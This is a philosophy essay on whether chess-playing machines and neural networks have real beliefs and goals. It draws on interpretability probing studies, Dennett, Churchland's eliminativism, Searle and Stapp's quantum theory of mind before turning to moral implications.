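### Did the experimenters put the beliefs there?

The Othello study counts against the view that a machine's beliefs exist only in its designer's words. Li and colleagues designed the training, but they didn't know beforehand whether the network would keep track of the board. Their first guess about how it did so was also partly wrong. They expected it to record each piece as black or white, but it recorded each as "mine" or "yours". If the board had existed only in their description of the network, that description would have been right from the start.

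A defender of the description-only view can still reply that the researchers discovered some *activations* and then chose to call them a belief. This reply is fair, since the activations could still fall well short of the four standards. But the defender has given up part of the original view by accepting that the network contains a state that varies with the board and guides its choice of moves. The defender now denies only that this is enough for belief. That denial needs a theory of belief to support it, and the fact that people also talk about the network doesn't provide one.

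Experimenters train probes to detect concepts they already know, such as passed pawns. McGrath and colleagues took their labels largely from formulas that people had written for other chess engines. If AlphaZero classifies positions in some unfamiliar way, probes for human concepts will match its categories only roughly.

But choosing what to probe for doesn't determine the result. Unlike the labels on Searle's wall, a probe has to give the right answers for positions that weren't used to train it. Researchers can also check whether it does equally well on an untrained network, which is why Nanda and colleagues included a network with random weights as one of their comparisons.

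Researchers can also start without a list of human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that helped explain its choices in complex positions. It kept only patterns that could be used to teach another network and were not already common in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and solved more of the test positions than they had before.

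Four players are too few to show much about how people learn. The researchers also still decided which positions to search and what counted as a useful pattern. The concepts had no established names, and the grandmasters tried to explain AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess terms, such as gaining space or restricting the opponent's pieces. They sometimes found that several terms applied to one concept but none fitted it exactly.

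## Does the same argument remove goals and beliefs from people?

Most of the writers so far have taken for granted that people have wants, such as the chess machine's opponent wanting to keep her queen, although a person's brain is a physical object too. Stapp's grid of small computers modeled a brain, and the belief with no entry of its own in the grid was a human belief.

Suppose someone argues that a chess machine's goal exists only in what people say about it, because a complete physical description of the machine wouldn't mention a goal. The parity problem is that this argument is just as strong or weak when applied to the machine's human opponent, because nothing in it depends on silicon or on having a programmer.

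The opponent may object that she can feel herself wanting to keep her queen. That might show that the argument is flawed, but it wouldn't make the argument work against machines. If her goal can be real without an entry in the physical description, so can the machine's. Anyone who wants to exempt people from the argument needs a premise that is true of the machine and false of her.

### Who does the describing?

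The description-only view also requires somebody to give the description. If the machine's goal exists only in what its designer says, the designer has to mean what she says, because ink that happened to spill in the shape of "it wants to win" would not describe anything. So the designer needs beliefs of her own.

Perhaps a person's beliefs also exist only in a description, such as a colleague's remark that she believes the program plays to win. But the colleague has to mean something by that remark, and we can ask whether what he means also depends on someone's description. It doesn't help if the two of them describe each other, since neither would mean anything until the other did. So at least one person must have beliefs that don't depend on a describer.

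Dennett's 1971 paper seems open to this objection, because he defined an intentional system relative to someone's strategy for predicting it. He also wrote that without intentional systems that can talk, there would be "no ascribing beliefs, no theorizing". He would probably answer as he did about loans of intelligence. If scientists can explain how the predictor makes her predictions, using only parts that understand nothing, they don't need another person to interpret her. But they would also have shown that a purely physical system can describe things, which makes it harder to insist that a purely physical system can't have goals.

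Someone who holds the description-only view of machines therefore can't rely on the argument from physics. Her view requires people to have real beliefs in order to describe machines, and the argument would imply that they have none. She needs some other reason to treat people differently from machines.

### Giving up beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, anyone who denies that some type of thing exists is, in principle, an eliminativist about it. David Hume was arguably an eliminativist about the self. In this sense, many people are eliminativists about machines' wants. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought we should seriously consider being eliminativists about everyone's beliefs and desires.

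Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday talk about minds is a theory, which he called *folk psychology*. One of its laws is roughly that if someone wants something, believes that a certain action would bring it about, and can take that action, she will take it unless she has conflicting desires or a better plan. He compared such laws to the law that an object of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The laws of folk psychology relate propositions rather than numbers, but they can be false just as physical laws can. He thought that even an opponent who was certain of her own wants could be mistaken, as people were when they were certain that they could see the heavens turning.

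Paul Churchland gave several reasons for thinking folk psychology is probably false. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone runs to catch a ball, and it does not easily explain how infants learn before they have language. We explain people's actions hardly any better than Sophocles did, though we no longer explain storms by the sea's anger. Churchland also saw little prospect of fitting beliefs and desires into neuroscience.

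Stapp presents eliminativism as one philosophical response to classical physics' picture of the world. But Churchland's case depends on how badly folk psychology performs, not on beliefs being missing from a list of particles and fields. Chemical compounds are missing from that list too, and he held up chemistry as a model of a successful theory. A defender can reply that folk psychology can explain why someone moved her queen without also explaining sleep.

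Churchland also argued that the functional definitions philosophers use to defend the existence of beliefs could protect a bad theory from criticism. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry replaced their theory, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" meant being in a functional state, shared by anything that reflects light, melts when heated, and combines in certain ways with other things in that state. Many different materials could have fit this definition, and the alchemist could have claimed that chemists were merely describing a lower level.

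Even if we can define "the goal of winning material" by what it does, we still need evidence that the definition identifies something worth recognizing. We have some evidence for the chess machine, because engineers can change the piece values and predict how its play will change.

A common objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, because Churchland is asking us to *believe* that there are no beliefs. According to *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes, Churchland replies that this begs the question by assuming that accepting a theory means having a belief in the folk-psychological sense. He compared the objection to a vitalist, who holds that living things need a vital force, arguing that a biologist who denies this force must be dead, so her words mean nothing. The philosopher William Lycan, who opposes eliminativism, lists such "cognitive suicide" arguments but says that his own case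 relies on none of them.

Churchland's answer shows that he hasn't contradicted himself. But eliminativists still have to explain asserting or accepting a theory without appealing to beliefs, as biologists could explain being alive without appealing to a vital force. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the new account would replace beliefs or just describe them more accurately.

If Churchland is right, neither the chess machine nor its human opponent wanted to keep their queen. His argument therefore gives no reason to treat them differently. It also undermines the description-only view, which relies on people meaning what they say.

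A programmed machine could even have a stronger claim to goals and beliefs than a person. Churchland remarked that engineers build artefacts to fit a specification, so when an artefact doesn't match its specification, the artefact is at fault. A programmer could therefore build a machine that stored sentences as beliefs and goals and followed the laws of folk psychology, whether or not brains work that way. Churchland might compare this machine to the alchemists' artificial gold, which had the right appearance but the wrong structure. He did expect people to build machines with real intelligence eventually.

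### Searle and the sleeping chess player

Searle does not object to the view that the world consists entirely of particles and fields of force. As Stapp quotes him, he holds that brains cause conscious states, that these states are higher-level features of the brain, and that they exist only as somebody's experience. He therefore rejects, at least for people, the inference that something does not exist if physics has no term for it.

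But most of a person's beliefs aren't conscious at any given moment. Even when the opponent is asleep, she still believes that bishops move diagonally. Searle needs to explain why this is a real belief and the machine's stored information isn't. He does so in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* with the *Connection Principle*, which says that an unconscious state has intentionality of its own only if it could, in principle, become conscious.

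Searle's argument starts from the fact that people think of things in particular ways. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O if she doesn't know that they are the same. Her behaviour won't show which she wants, since reaching for one is reaching for the other, and Searle thinks that facts about her neurons wouldn't settle it either. While she is asleep, however, her desire consists only of neurons. He concludes that it can be a desire for water rather than H₂O only because those neurons could produce a conscious thought about water.

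Searle's argument also rules out some of what scientists attribute to human minds. Many linguists think speakers follow rules of grammar that they could never become aware of. He says there are no such mental rules, only brain processes that work as if they followed rules. So he judges parts of the human brain by the same standard as the chess machine, whose 9 and −6 presumably could never become conscious.

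Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from the ersatz kind. Dretske appeals to learning to make that distinction, and Millikan appeals to selection. A machine could also represent one thing in two ways. If it stored "the piece that pins my knight" and "the piece on b5" separately, it might act on one entry and not the other, even when both referred to the same bishop. Searle would answer that the entries are only symbols until people interpret them, but that answer depends on his earlier arguments about symbols.

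Another difficulty is what "in principle" allows. Searle accepts that someone could have an unconscious desire for water even if some blockage always stopped it from becoming conscious, because the same brain state produces a conscious desire in other people. But we can imagine creatures who are conscious of the grammatical rules their brains apply. If our brains were in the same states as theirs, we could equally say that a blockage stopped us from becoming conscious of the rules.

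Searle's view justifies treating the opponent and the machine differently if beliefs require consciousness and the machine can't be conscious. Classical physics doesn't support either claim. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle also allowed that people might build a thinking machine if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but held that a program alone wouldn't be enough.

### Stapp's quantum choices

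Stapp would rather keep beliefs and replace the physics. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a *wave function*, which gives the probabilities of different results. Suppose that a pointer swings to the right if a detector registers a particle and otherwise stays still. The basic equation can lead to a wave function that includes both positions of the pointer, and both of the matching states of an observer's brain. Yet anyone who looks sees only one position. On one interpretation, an event called a *collapse* selects one alternative and removes the rest. Following the physicists John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, Stapp links this event to consciousness. (Other interpretations do without collapse or give consciousness no special role.)

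In Stapp's theory, an alert brain prepares plans of action, which he calls templates. Quantum uncertainty leads it to prepare several at once, such as one chess plan to move the queen and another to defend her with a knight. A conscious event then actualizes one, and the body carries it out. The probability of each template depends roughly on how many of the brain's parallel computations lead to it. If 80 out of 100 led to moving the queen, the brain would select that plan about 80 per cent of the time.

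He also thinks quantum mechanics solves the problem of how a thought can be a whole. His reasoning is easier to follow if we go back to the screen of three pixels:

| Description | Numbers needed | What each number is about |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3 | One pixel |
| Classical, with probabilities | 2³ = 8 | One complete picture |
| Quantum | 2 × 2³ = 16 | One complete picture |

The quantum description uses two numbers for each picture, one for its probability and one for an angle that makes the alternatives behave like waves. For a brain, each pair would refer to a state of the entire brain. Stapp concludes that the physical description can include a belief as a distinct element, without an outside observer to combine the parts.

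But the table shows that entries for whole pictures already appear when we add ordinary probabilities. Stapp can reply that those probabilities only record our ignorance, whereas the wave function describes real tendencies in nature. Even so, the quantum description of a steam engine or a chess machine would also have entries for the whole system. Only the collapse could distinguish people from these machines, and Stapp leaves open whether collapses also occur outside human brains.

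Stapp's theory suggests one difference between people and chess machines. Dennett noted in 1971 that quantum uncertainties cancel out in a digital computer unless someone builds in a device that magnifies them, such as a radium randomizer. An ordinary chess machine would therefore prepare only one move, leaving a conscious event nothing to choose between. Stapp adds that consciousness is a real quantum process, so a program that simulated it would not be conscious.

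A randomizer that chose between A and B would give the machine alternatives, but it wouldn't make the machine want its queen. Stapp agrees that blind chance isn't enough, because a person's options have to reflect her needs and values. But in his theory, the brain's automatic processes build those needs and values into the options before the conscious event. The piece values do something similar in the chess machine. So the part of his theory that most resembles having a goal doesn't seem to need a collapse.

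The physicist Pierre Noyes (1994), in *Stapp's Quantum Dualism*, reviewed an earlier version of Stapp's theory. He argued that it left mind and matter as two separate things, that nobody had tested it in brain research, and that ignoring evolutionary biology was a glaring error. He also objected to Stapp's claim that it is "unthinkable" for nature to make a choice with no basis, because biologists explain a great deal by chance variation and selection. Stapp's 1995 papers partly answer the last two criticisms. He argues that evolution would favour collapses at the level of whole plans, and he accepts chance as part of current theory, though he suspects it conceals an unknown cause. The papers don't report any test of the theory.

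*The world according to quantum mechanics* objects that Stapp has no criterion for distinguishing the brain activity that corresponds to mental states from other brain activity. Without one, we can't use his theory to determine where collapses happen in a person, let alone whether they could happen in a machine.

Physicists have also raised an objection from *decoherence*, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings stop its possible states from interfering with each other. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while the processes involved in thinking take a thousandth of a second or more. The interference would therefore disappear at least ten billion times too quickly to play a part in thought.

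This counts heavily against any theory in which the brain thinks by means of such interference. It counts less against Stapp's 1995 version, in which the alternatives have already separated when the conscious event selects one. Decoherence separates the alternatives without explaining why only one of them happens, but it does make them behave like ordinary possibilities with ordinary probabilities. If conscious choices follow those probabilities, as Stapp's theory requires, a person's behaviour would look the same if weighted dice had made the choices. That leaves little evidence for a special power that people have and machines lack.

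### Rejecting the argument for both

The remaining option is to say that the argument from physics fails for people and machines alike. On this view, the list of local values leaves out the opponent's desire to keep her queen and any goal in the machine, just as it leaves out the cooling fan, and that is no reason to doubt the desire or the goal.

This solves the parity problem without showing that the machine has any goals. It also removes one obstacle to solving the describer problem, because a person can be a physical system and still mean what she says. Someone who accepts this solution can still distinguish people from machines by their consciousness, by how they acquired their goals, or by how much they can think about. Dennett called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", since it only plays chess, and no person or animal does only that. But these differences need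 their own arguments, and some may not apply to every machine.

### What follows morally?

Stapp thinks the physical picture matters because people's values depend on how they see themselves. He writes that people learned from classical mechanics to regard their actions as settled before they were born, which weakened the idea that they are responsible for what they do. Someone who believes he is worthless and selfish will probably act that way, while someone with a better opinion of himself may try to live up to it. Stapp hopes that quantum mechanics will restore people's sense of choice and meaning. He also thinks that its connections between distant things make it rational to believe that harming others is harming oneself.

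He may be right that people's beliefs about themselves affect how they behave, but he cites no experiments, and a discouraging belief could still be true. Whether determinism would remove responsibility is a separate question. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, hold that someone can be responsible for an action that came from her own wants and reasoning, even if earlier causes determined them.

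It is also unclear whether quantum chance would help. Stapp himself wrote in 1982, in a passage Noyes quotes, that any play of chance would falsify the idea that he makes a true choice. If a random event determines whether the opponent keeps a promise, she seems to have less control over it than if her own values had determined it.

Dennett separates predicting a system from judging its moral status. He says people can treat a chess computer as an intentional system regardless of its place in "the community of moral agents" or whether it is conscious. He thinks it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is morally responsible. A player can assume the machine wants to win without blaming it for winning or feeling guilty about switching it off.

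Dennett describes an asylum attendant who manages a patient by exploiting the patient's habit of doing the opposite of what people suggest. The attendant has largely stopped treating the patient as a rational agent and is predicting him from the design stance, but it doesn't follow that the patient has lost his moral claims on the attendant.

Dennett's point is about what people commit themselves to when they adopt the intentional stance. It leaves open what would follow if a machine really had desires. On some theories of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. Someone who accepts such a theory and thinks the chess machine really wants to keep its queen would have to consider whether losing the queen is bad for the machine.
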